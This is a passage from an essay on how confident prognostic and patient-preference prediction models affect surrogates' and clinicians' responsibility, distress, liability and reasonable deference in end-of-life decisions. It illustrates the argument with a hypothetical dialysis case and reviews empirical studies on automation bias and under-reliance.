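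Staff rated their moral distress from 0 to 10. Among the 71 who answered at the start and after six months, the average did not fall (3.1, then 3.3). Among the 74 who answered at the start and after a year, it fell from 3.0 to 2.0. The fall was almost the same for doctors and advanced practice providers (1.00) as for nurses and other staff (1.02), but it was statistically significant only for nurses and other staff, probably because the doctors' group had just 30 people. The study had no comparison group and many staff did not complete the later surveys, so something other than the meetings may explain the change. The share of staff thinking of leaving because of moral distress did not change significantly.

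If the meetings did help, it may be because staff heard why colleagues disagreed with them, and a model's percentage cannot provide those reasons. One of the German doctors similarly valued ethics consultations because the team and the relatives stop to ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient would want it. A hospital could test a prognostic model by holding these meetings with and without the model's output and measuring the distress of doctors and nurses separately.

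## Feeling responsible, being responsible and being held responsible

Suppose Ruth and Martin refuse dialysis for their mother, Mrs Hallam, after hearing the two predictions, and she dies two days later. Ruth lies awake thinking that she ended her mother's life. Martin tells himself that the predictions had already settled the matter. Their aunt blames Martin but not Ruth, because he gave the doctors the answer over the telephone. Yet Ruth and Martin had the same information, talked it over and agreed on the answer.

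Ruth feels far more responsible than Martin. Being responsible depends on what a person did and understood, and by that standard they are equally responsible. Being held responsible depends on other people, who may blame, thank, discipline or sue. The aunt holds only Martin responsible, while a court might ignore both of them and ask whether the intensivist took proper care.

Being responsible for a decision also differs from being at fault. If refusing dialysis was reasonable, Ruth and Martin are responsible for it but have done nothing wrong. A prediction could therefore make Ruth feel less guilty without changing what she is answerable for.

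### Causing an outcome and knowing enough about it

Moral responsibility usually has two conditions, which *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) takes from the philosophical literature. A person is responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions contributed to it (the causal condition) and they understood the situation well enough (the epistemic condition).

Surrogates who have seen a prediction usually still meet the causal condition for responsibility. The doctors were waiting for Ruth and Martin's answer, and a different answer would have led to dialysis, even if they simply followed the prediction. They would not meet the condition if the hospital never offered dialysis to patients with a predicted risk above 85% and the doctors asked them only out of courtesy, because their consent would then change nothing, however responsible they felt.

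How much they contribute depends on facts they cannot know. If the true risk of death with dialysis is 60% rather than 90%, refusing it takes away a 40% chance of survival rather than a 10% chance.

A prediction can help or hinder Ruth in meeting the epistemic condition for responsibility. With a reliable prediction, she knows more about what she is choosing, so she is more fully responsible than someone who guesses. She may still feel less responsible, because the choice seems clearer. An unreliable prediction leaves her thinking she understands her mother's chances when she does not.

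Whether that ignorance excuses Ruth depends on what she could reasonably have found out. She cannot audit a prognostic model, but the intensivist can at least ask whether anyone has tested it on patients with sepsis, and how its developers counted deaths that followed a decision to stop treatment. Relying on the same false 90% figure might therefore be excusable for Ruth but not for the doctor. The hospital managers who bought the model have even less excuse, because they had more time to ask.

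### Nobody to blame, or too many people

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can properly be responsible. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* describes the argument that such gaps open up as decision-making systems become more autonomous. On this argument, the people involved fail one of the two conditions, because they lacked control or could not have known, and the machine cannot answer for what it does. The paper connects this to an older dispute about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. Martin might resent a wrong prediction, but he could not expect an apology from the system that made it.

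The models that Ruth and Martin face are only advisory, so a person always makes the final decision. A gap in responsibility could still arise from the hidden errors described earlier. Suppose the 90% was far too pessimistic, but Ruth had no way of knowing, the intensivist had asked sensible questions, and the developers had tested the model honestly with tests that could not detect the error. Mrs Hallam would have lost a real chance of recovery, and everyone involved would have a fair excuse.

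More often there will be too many candidates for responsibility. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) use that term for situations in which people could attribute responsibility to several agents and in several ways. They distinguish causal, moral and legal diffusion. Their example is an AI-driven "digital tumor board", modelled on the meetings where specialists agree on cancer treatment. In Mrs Hallam's case, the candidates would include her children, the intensivist, the hospital and the developers.

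The same word also has a psychological meaning. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes the worry that clinicians feel less accountable when many parties are involved, and therefore check an AI recommendation less carefully. That can happen even when everyone knows who is answerable. Feeling less accountable for this reason would be a mistake, because a person's responsibility does not shrink just because others share it. If three people push a car over a cliff, each can be fully responsible. Learning that the developers were careless would give Ruth someone else to blame, but it would not by itself make her less responsible for her own answer.

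### When only one option is left

Faas and colleagues tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when a computer narrows their options. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant supervised an autonomous delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Something went wrong in every flight, and the participant had up to seven seconds to select one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. On the last flight every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on scales from 1 to 7.

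Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in each of the groups with two, four or six actions, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less, which fits the two conditions for responsibility. Faas and colleagues write in the abstract that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change, but their results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions, so the finding about participants' own responsibility is firmer.

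The last flight also shows that people can feel more responsible without being more able to prevent harm. No available action could have saved the drone, yet participants with six actions to choose from felt more responsible than those with one. They presumably did not know that every option would fail. A daughter whose mother would have died with or without dialysis may be in the same position.

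A 90% prediction leaves Ruth and Martin with two options. If the drone result carries over, their sense of responsibility should stay much as it was, which suggests that the prediction will neither relieve them nor make them careless. A doctor who says that nothing else can be done comes closer to removing an option, as greying out a button did for the drone supervisors. In the experiments by Botti and colleagues described earlier, hearing that statement removed the extra distress of choosing. Drone supervisors with only one action rejected it 22 times in about 700 decisions, but rejecting it could not save the drone. If Martin objects to withholding dialysis, however, his mother can receive it.

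The comparison is limited because the participants had seconds to decide, had no relationship with the drone and faced no real consequences. More importantly for a study of confident predictions, the AI removed options but never stated how sure it was, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a 99% prediction feels more like a single option than a 70% prediction does.

### Following advice and being blamed for it

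*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment on how other people judge someone who took advice. Human volunteers and GPT-4 first wrote advice for a choice about money. Sixty decision-makers then either kept 100 points or kept 60 and gave 40 to a climate charity. Some had read advice to be selfish, some advice to be generous, and some no advice.

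A representative sample of 633 US adults judged these choices. Each had 70 points, convertible into money, and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. Evaluators knew what the advice had recommended and whether it came from a person or an AI. On average, they spent the following on punishing a selfish choice:

| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From an AI |
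|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

The average punishment was 5.41 with no advice, so following selfish advice reduced it by about a fifth, and going against generous advice increased it. Whether a person or an AI gave the advice made no significant difference.

Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. Evaluators seemed to hold people slightly more responsible for following an AI than for following a person, but the gap is only about two points, and Leib and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Evaluators also had to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide.

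Ruth and Martin are not choosing between themselves and a charity, so we can infer little about them from the sizes of these effects, but the direction may carry over. If relatives and colleagues judge as these evaluators did, they would blame Martin less for following the preference predictor than for overruling it and being wrong, and they might blame him no more for trusting a model than for trusting a doctor. Leib and colleagues also cite their own earlier research, in which people felt the same level of shared responsibility whether the advice they received came from an AI or a person.

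### Swayed, but still the author of the choice

Ruth could also follow a model and feel that the decision was entirely her own. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people give an answer after hearing a unanimous group give a wrong one. The 165 participants, in Russia, answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of these, the other answers went against what most people in Russia would consider right.

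One group answered during a video call with six actors who posed as fellow participants. A second heard short answers from what they believed was an AI, and a third heard the AI's answers with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. The AI was actually a researcher playing recordings in a robotic voice. A control group answered with no outside influence.

Venerina and colleagues report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and that the AI that gave no reasons influenced them less. Their index is hard to interpret because they count a smaller distance from answers derived from the control group as more conformity, even though that group had nobody to conform to. The ranking needs to be replicated with a clearer measure.

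Participants gave each answer aloud and then answered again on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Apparently, people said things they did not believe to please the actors, and had no such motive with the AI. Venerina and colleagues infer that participants in the AI group had really changed their minds, but they did not check whether the change lasted.

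The evidence on authorship comes from interviews with some participants. One, who had heard the AI's reasons, acknowledged "something of a hint" but felt that "the authorship was mine". The researchers offer these interviews as illustrations, so we cannot say how many people felt this way. The interviews are consistent with a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues, cited by Venerina and colleagues, in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its influence on them.

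If families react similarly, a P4 that gives reasons might sway Ruth without easing her burden, since she would still regard the decision as hers. She would be right, because someone who hears, understands and accepts an argument is responsible for acting on it, wherever the argument came from. A fluent argument that she cannot check is more worrying, because she would feel that she understood more than she did.

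### "De facto, the P4 will decide"

Starke and Jox (2024) make the case that preference predictors threaten responsibility in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, a reply to the P4 proposal of Earp and colleagues. They doubt that language models can do the job, but for this argument they assume that developers have solved the technical problems. It has five steps:

1. Once people know that a P4 predicts better than surrogates, surrogates will be neither able nor allowed to disregard it.
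2. The P4 will then decide in practice, even if a surrogate formally remains in charge.
3. A P4 is a statistical model and cannot take on the ethical responsibility that belongs to a value judgement about treatment.
4. In decisions at the end of life, nobody can check afterwards whether the answer was right, so whoever decides has to live with the responsibility.
5. Because this is distressing, surrogates, professionals and even patients will be tempted to hand the decision to the machine.

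Starke and Jox conclude that the very distress a P4 is meant to relieve is a reason for great caution before introducing one.

The claim that nobody could disregard an accurate predictor is partly about psychology and partly about rules. Hospitals and legislators decide whether surrogates may overrule a prediction. Earp and colleagues think surrogates who have legal authority should decide what part the P4 plays. It is harder to say whether surrogates would feel able to overrule it, because nobody has put them in that position. At present they would have good grounds to do so, because the predictors tested so far are right about 70% of the time, which falls short of the established superiority that Starke and Jox have in mind.

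Someone who always follows a predictor could still be the one making the decisions. In *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, Makins (2024) argues that much of the dispute about the PPP comes from confusing prediction with decision-making. Makins holds that three prominent objections to the PPP count only against letting its output alone determine the choice, and that they support using it as evidence. A sailor who stays in harbour whenever the forecast warns of a storm still decides whether to sail. Similarly, Ruth could follow every accurate prediction because she has judged that her mother's wishes should settle the matter and that the prediction is good evidence of them.

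Starke and Jox could accept all this and reply that they are describing hospital practice rather than concepts. It then matters how staff treat a surrogate who disagrees with the prediction. If Martin has to give reasons for rejecting it but Ruth doesn't have to give any for accepting it, the burden of proof described earlier makes the prediction work like a ruling that the family must appeal against. Makins's distinction gives hospitals something to aim for, and a hospital would come closer to it by asking both Martin and Ruth for their reasons.

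Some defenders of predictors do not commit to keeping a human in charge. Earp and colleagues leave open whether a P4 should supplement or replace surrogates when the two conflict. They also mention Hubbard and Greenblum's argument that AI should take over from the family if it is more accurate and less biased. Earp and colleagues concede that a language model can sound confident however weak the basis for its prediction, which could lead people to rely on it too much. In *Ethical Issues in the Potential Use of Predictors of Patient Preferences*, Bravo and Bernier analysed 65 publications on these questions. They favour developing predictors, provided these tools support human decisions and do not replace them.

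Patients might have their own view about who should decide. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what the patient wants. Those patients were not choosing between their family and a P4, so the figure does not show that the rest would prefer a P4. But if Mrs Hallam had asked for a predictor to settle such questions, Ruth would be carrying out her mother's wish by deferring to it, and it would be odd to call that evading responsibility.

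Nearly all philosophers would agree that a statistical model cannot bear responsibility, but ordinary people seem less sure. The drone supervisors rated the AI just as responsible as its developer, and evaluators in the money experiment assigned over a third of the responsibility to an AI whose selfish advice someone had followed. A family could therefore feel that the model had taken the responsibility from them when it had not. Someone who lets a coin toss decide is responsible for having used the coin. Likewise, if Ruth lets the model decide, she is responsible for doing so, and so is the doctor who encouraged her, whether or not deferring is a good way to decide.

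The evidence that distress tempts people to hand over such decisions is mixed, and none of it comes from hospitals. *Only a Coward hides behind AI?* (Freisinger and Schneider, 2021) studied decisions about laying off staff and found that people were less willing to delegate to an AI when they were deciding on someone else's behalf. Leib and colleagues cite a study of experienced managers who preferred human advice to an algorithm's when they wanted to share responsibility. But they also cite research in which people cheated more when they could delegate the dishonest decision to an AI, so machines seem to help people distance themselves from acts they are ashamed of. Nearly all of the experienced surrogates interviewed about the PPP wanted to control how it was used. Relatives might feel differently after several nights beside a patient on a ventilator, but researchers would have to ask them.

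### Whether less guilt is a loss

If Ruth and Martin considered the evidence honestly and chose what their mother would have wanted, Ruth's guilt is undeserved because she did nothing wrong. A prediction that helps her see this corrects a painful mistake, and correcting it seems to harm no one.

One objection is that we would think less of a daughter who felt nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for the pain of having caused a death without being at fault, as when a careful lorry driver runs over a child. Most of us would think less of a driver who didn't feel it. But agent-regret differs from guilt, and Ruth can feel it while knowing that she chose well. Relief would go too far only if she came to think that her mother's death had nothing to do with her.

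Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which people carry a heavy burden whatever they do, and he counts being able to accept certain gaps as an advantage of autonomous machines. His argument is most persuasive when the options are so evenly balanced that more thought would not help. Letting a machine decide would then spare the family that burden and do the patient little harm. The argument fits Mrs Hallam's case less well. Her children disagree because each remembers something relevant, and they could still learn more by talking.

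Some guilt is deserved, and losing it does some harm. Suppose the intensivist presented the 90% risk without finding out whether anyone had tested the model on patients like Mrs Hallam. Or suppose Martin never mentioned his mother's cancer treatment because disputing the number seemed pointless. Guilt would help each of them recognise a real failing. That matters more for the intensivist, since she may use the same model with another family next week and could do better.

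The effect of relief also depends on when it comes. Before the decision, feeling responsible for it may lead Ruth to ask how the doctors reached the 90% and what her mother said about her neighbour, and relief might make her stop asking. After the death, relief can no longer affect her mother's care. If a hospital wants to spare families undeserved guilt, a doctor can tell Ruth afterwards that she decided carefully and explain why the decision was reasonable. Nobody has to tell her beforehand that a model has taken the responsibility away.

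### Who is liable

Clinicians in other interviews shared the worries about legal blame described earlier. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the doctor's fault. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), another interview study, suggests that AI could become one more diagnostic measure against which others hold doctors accountable. Patients also see the doctor as responsible. One said that responsibility stays with "the one who is holding the knife" in *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*.

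The law is broadly consistent with their view. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes malpractice law in the United States and Germany. In both countries, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The standard is what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, a lay jury commonly decides after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed experts.

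The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not settle who compensates an injured patient. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective program can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. Each country's own law still governs claims against doctors.

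Courts have decided too few cases about medical AI to show how they will apply these rules, so researchers have used hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. In their version, a woman with ovarian cancer suffers harm after receiving either a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

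| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

For US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. For German doctors, it raised the rating by 0.76 points when the dose was non-standard, and the smaller difference for a standard dose could be due to chance. German courts rely on experts like these doctors, so an AI's support might protect a doctor who departs from usual practice. However, the researchers recruited fewer doctors than they had hoped, all from academic hospitals, and tested a single cancer case.

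In radiology, rejecting a correct AI finding looks especially risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed without using AI, just over 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When both had missed it, the share fell from 50% to a third if participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

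The same research group then tested whether the doctor's way of working matters. In the study described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% thought the duty of care had not been met. When the radiologist had also read the scan before the warning, the figure was 53%. Participants may simply have given credit for visible effort. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but this radiologist overruled it. It is unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

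These experiments were all about doctors, and none asked how people would judge a relative. They also describe errors that came to light. A later scan can reveal a missed bleed, but when a patient dies without dialysis, it is hard to prove that the pessimistic prediction her doctor followed was wrong. If Mrs Hallam's intensivist had overruled the prediction and Mrs Hallam had died after three weeks on machines, a lawyer could find the 90% prediction in the notes. A doctor who wanted only to protect herself would therefore have a reason to follow a pessimistic prediction even when she doubted it.

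## When deferring to a confident model is reasonable, and when it is not

Self-protection alone is a bad reason for a doctor to follow a pessimistic prediction, but there are better ones. If a model is right more often than the intensivist, or than Ruth and Martin, following it could give Mrs Hallam a better chance of the treatment she would have wanted. But every model makes mistakes, and people who overrule it do not always do so in the right cases.

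### What counts as deference

Deferring to a model means adopting its output because the model gave it, rather than deciding for one's own reasons. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that Ruth's mother would refuse dialysis, and Ruth then tells the doctors not to start it. If the 90% is her whole reason, she is deferring. If she weighs it alongside her mother's remark about the neighbour and Martin's memory of the cancer treatment, she is using it as evidence. If she had made up her mind before she heard the number, she merely agrees with it. The doctors hear the same answer in all three cases, so a hospital cannot measure how often families defer by counting how often their decisions match the model's prediction.

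Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should lead one to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information against it. The intensivist would make one if she gave up on Mrs Hallam because of the 90%, even though the patient's kidneys had started working again that morning. In an omission error, a clinician fails to do something, such as ask about a patient's wishes, because the system did not prompt her.

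Automation bias is always a mistake, but deferring to a model can be reasonable. Ruth can reasonably defer if she has good reason to think the model is reliable and knows of nothing that counts against its answer. If she has read a letter in which her mother accepted dialysis, she would be wrong to defer in the same way.

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, set a stricter standard, arguing that decision support becomes "decision substitution" when a tool is so complex that no clinician could assess everything behind its recommendation in a reasonable time. Few modern prognostic models would meet that standard. But doctors also rely on laboratory results without retracing the chemistry, and nobody thinks the laboratory makes their decisions. It matters more whether they have good evidence that the results are reliable for patients like theirs. Janhonen and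 colleagues are more convincing when they warn that clinicians under pressure to work quickly are tempted to adopt recommendations with little or no assessment.

### Why following the better predictor can make sense

If a model answers yes-or-no questions more accurately than a person does, it is right in most of the cases where they disagree. Someone who cannot tell which of those cases the model gets wrong will do best by always following it. The same argument would apply to a colleague with a better record.

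*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, shows who was right when a reader and an AI system disagreed about a mammogram:

| Reader | Disagreements | AI right | Reader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 319 | 174 (55%) | 145 (45%) |
| Senior residents | 380 | 238 (63%) | 142 (37%) |
| Junior residents | 838 | 560 (67%) | 278 (33%) |

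Every group would have done better by siding with the AI when they disagreed with it. But a consultant who always sided with the AI would have given up a correct reading in almost half of those disagreements, so consultants had much more to gain than the other groups did from working out when to trust themselves.

Physicians can also gain little from using a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

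Results like these have led some experts to question whether doctors should have the last word. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on a *JAMA* perspective article which argued that AI could deliver better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. His reply is a good reason not to treat the choice about Mrs Hallam's dialysis as only a diagnosis, though it doesn't show that doctors should overrule a more accurate diagnosis.

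### How good the overrides have to be

Suppose a preference predictor answers yes-or-no questions about treatment correctly in 80 of 100 cases, and a surrogate does so in 68, the average that Shalowitz and colleagues found. The 80 is an assumption, since most of the predictors tested so far are right about 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong where the surrogate is wrong. The 100 cases then divide as follows:

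| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 54.4 | 25.6 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 13.6 | 6.4 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

They disagree in 25.6 + 13.6 = 39.2 cases, and the model is right in 25.6 of these. A surrogate who always defers gets 80 cases right. She can do better only by overruling the model in some of the 13.6 cases where she alone is right, but she will also overrule it in some of the 25.6 cases where she is wrong. If *a* is the share of the 13.6 cases in which she overrules it and *b* is the share of the 25.6, then

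correct answers = 80 + 13.6 × *a* − 25.6 × *b*

If she rightly overrules the model in half of the 13.6 cases and wrongly in a tenth of the 25.6, she gains 6.8 correct answers and loses about 2.6. Her total is about 84, which is better than she or the model could do alone. The advantage disappears quickly when she chooses less well:

| How the surrogate overrules the model | Rightly (*a*) | Wrongly (*b*) | Correct out of 100 |
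|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 80.0 |
| Mostly when she is right | 50% | 10% | 84.2 |
| Less selectively | 50% | 25% | 80.4 |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 74.0 |
| Whenever they disagree | 100% | 100% | 68.0 |

A surrogate's own judgement beats deferring to the model only if *a* is at least 1.9 times *b* (25.6 / 13.6 ≈ 1.9). If the model is right in only 70 of 100 cases, the required ratio falls to 1.1, so a surrogate who is even slightly better than chance at spotting its errors should use her own judgement.

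The result also assumes that the surrogate's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose instead that the surrogate is right only when the 80% model is also right. They then disagree in 12 cases, and the model is right in all of them, so every override does harm. Errors could overlap in this way if developers trained a P4 partly on what relatives say about the patient, because the model would learn the relatives' mistakes.

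So far the example has treated all the model's answers as equally reliable, but if its probabilities are well calibrated, they indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong. When the model's confidence is 90% and a surrogate who is right 68% of the time disagrees, the model is right about 81% of the time. When they disagree and the model's confidence is only 60%, the surrogate is right about 59% of the time. It would therefore be sensible to follow confident answers and rely on one's own judgement otherwise. This assumes that surrogates are equally accurate in both kinds of case, but they may do worse when the model is less confident, since cases that are hard for the model may be hard for relatives too.

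### What Martin knows

People who know the patient can sometimes catch an error without knowing any statistics. If the intensivist mentions years of kidney disease that Mrs Hallam never had, Ruth and Martin will notice that something is wrong with the record, and any prognosis based on it becomes suspect.

A model can also make a sound prediction from its data and still miss something important. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends sending a patient home with physiotherapy. The patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives in a building without a lift, with stairs at the entrance and on the way to the bedroom. The recommendation may fit everything in the record, but a nurse who asked about the patient's home would know it was wrong.

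Martin's memory of the cancer treatment could be a fact of this kind. A PPP would not take the treatment into account. A P4 might already have included it from her health records, and Martin would then count it twice if he used it to correct the output. Before he objects, he should ask what information the model used.

He should also ask how strong his evidence is. A calibrated 90% means odds of nine to one that his mother would refuse. What he remembers makes acceptance more likely than refusal only if it is more than nine times as probable among patients like her who would accept dialysis as among those who would refuse it. Her acceptance of every cancer treatment is probably not strong enough evidence, because many people who accept cancer treatment would refuse dialysis in her present condition. If she had told him last year that she would accept dialysis to survive a crisis, that could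 be enough.

Ruth can defer to a model about her mother's chances or wishes, but doing so does not settle the value judgements described earlier, including how certain the family must be before they act.

The 84 correct answers in the example count every mistake equally, but some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that withholding dialysis from someone who would have wanted it is *k* times as bad as giving it to someone who would have refused. If the probability of refusal is *q*, withholding is the better choice only when

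*q* / (1 − *q*) > *k*

At 90%, this holds if *k* is below 9. The family might well set *k* high, because Mrs Hallam's death would be final and doctors can stop dialysis after a few days. They could fully accept the 90% figure and still ask for a short trial of dialysis.

### What clinicians do when they see a probability

Researchers have not yet measured how often surrogates follow real predictions about their relatives. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which clinicians make diagnoses with and without AI.

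Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, directly tested the effects of displayed confidence, but with only 28 participants. These were American radiologists, oncologists and other professionals, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked without help, then saw ten images with only the AI's suggestion, and then three sets of ten with a probability for each diagnosis as well. The AI was about 81% accurate overall. The researchers counted its confidence as high if the top probability was at least 90%, and low otherwise.

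Low model confidence made clinicians more cautious. Compared with suggestions that came without a probability, it reduced their trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.023) and their agreement by 0.19 points (p = 0.005). They also took longer to decide (p = 0.009).

The evidence on high confidence is much weaker. Rezaeian and colleagues write in their abstract that high confidence scores substantially increased trust, but their table shows a rise of only 0.10 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.169). They also conclude that high confidence made clinicians less accurate. The table shows accuracy falling by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). It would be strange for the smaller fall to be significant when the much larger one is far from significant, so the table may contain an error. If the two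 p-values were swapped, the significant fall belongs to the low-confidence images, which may simply have been harder. Everyone also saw the sets in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of misleading probabilities. Twenty radiology residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage and a short interpretation. For each case, a resident saw either a figure that fitted the experts' view or one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. The ten early-stage residents chose the right management in 77% of cases with a fitting figure and 45% with a misleading one. In malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92%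 to 48%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 91% and 89%.

Advanced residents also noticed the misleading estimates. Their median confidence in them was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. Nobody judged a case without an AI estimate, so the experiment cannot show how much the estimates that fit the case helped or how much the misleading ones harmed. Ruth and Martin are more like the early-stage residents when they are given a prognosis, because they lack the training to check it. They are better placed to judge a prediction about their mother's wishes.

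Showing a model's uncertainty does not reliably prevent mistakes. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores alongside an AI's classifications of blood cells, but still agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts no warning of those errors. By contrast, *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface design, found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong.

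A model can also make people surer of a decision without changing it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, averaging about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6 otherwise. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with AI. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. No comparison group reread the images without AI, so a second look may account for some of the extra confidence.

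### When doctors ignore good advice

Under-reliance means rejecting a model's output when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. It gets less attention than automation bias but can do as much harm. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. In the study, 223 German dermatologists rated 24 sets of skin images on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". After each rating, they saw the AI's position on the same scale, for example 83% malignant, and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate.

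In 1,384 cases a dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, but the AI's advice led to a correct final answer in only 139 of them (10%). The dermatologists were much better at resisting bad advice. They kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. With the AI's advice, their overall accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have been right in 19 of 24 cases (79%).

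The 10% figure probably understates the AI's influence, because Küper and colleagues counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after correct advice therefore still counted as ignoring it. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, which helped them when its advice was wrong but hurt them when it was right.

A smaller study suggests the same pattern. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians and trainees whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each participant judged four real cases, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis but displayed no probability. When the software was right, clinicians decided correctly in 9 of 16 cases and trainees in 11 of 16. When it was wrong, clinicians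 still decided correctly in 4 of 6 cases, but trainees did so in none of 4.

Leroy and colleagues see the trainees' 0% as a sign of automation bias and suggest that experienced clinicians may be too sceptical of correct suggestions. Both ideas are plausible, but four decisions are far too few to establish the first, and the difference between 9 and 11 could easily be due to chance. Overall, participants were right in 57% of cases with the software and 67% without it, and that difference was not significant either.

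One case shows that people can miss decisive evidence with or without software. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in a child's notes stating that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and four of the six participants who saw its suggestion made the wrong decision, as did three of the six who judged the case without it.

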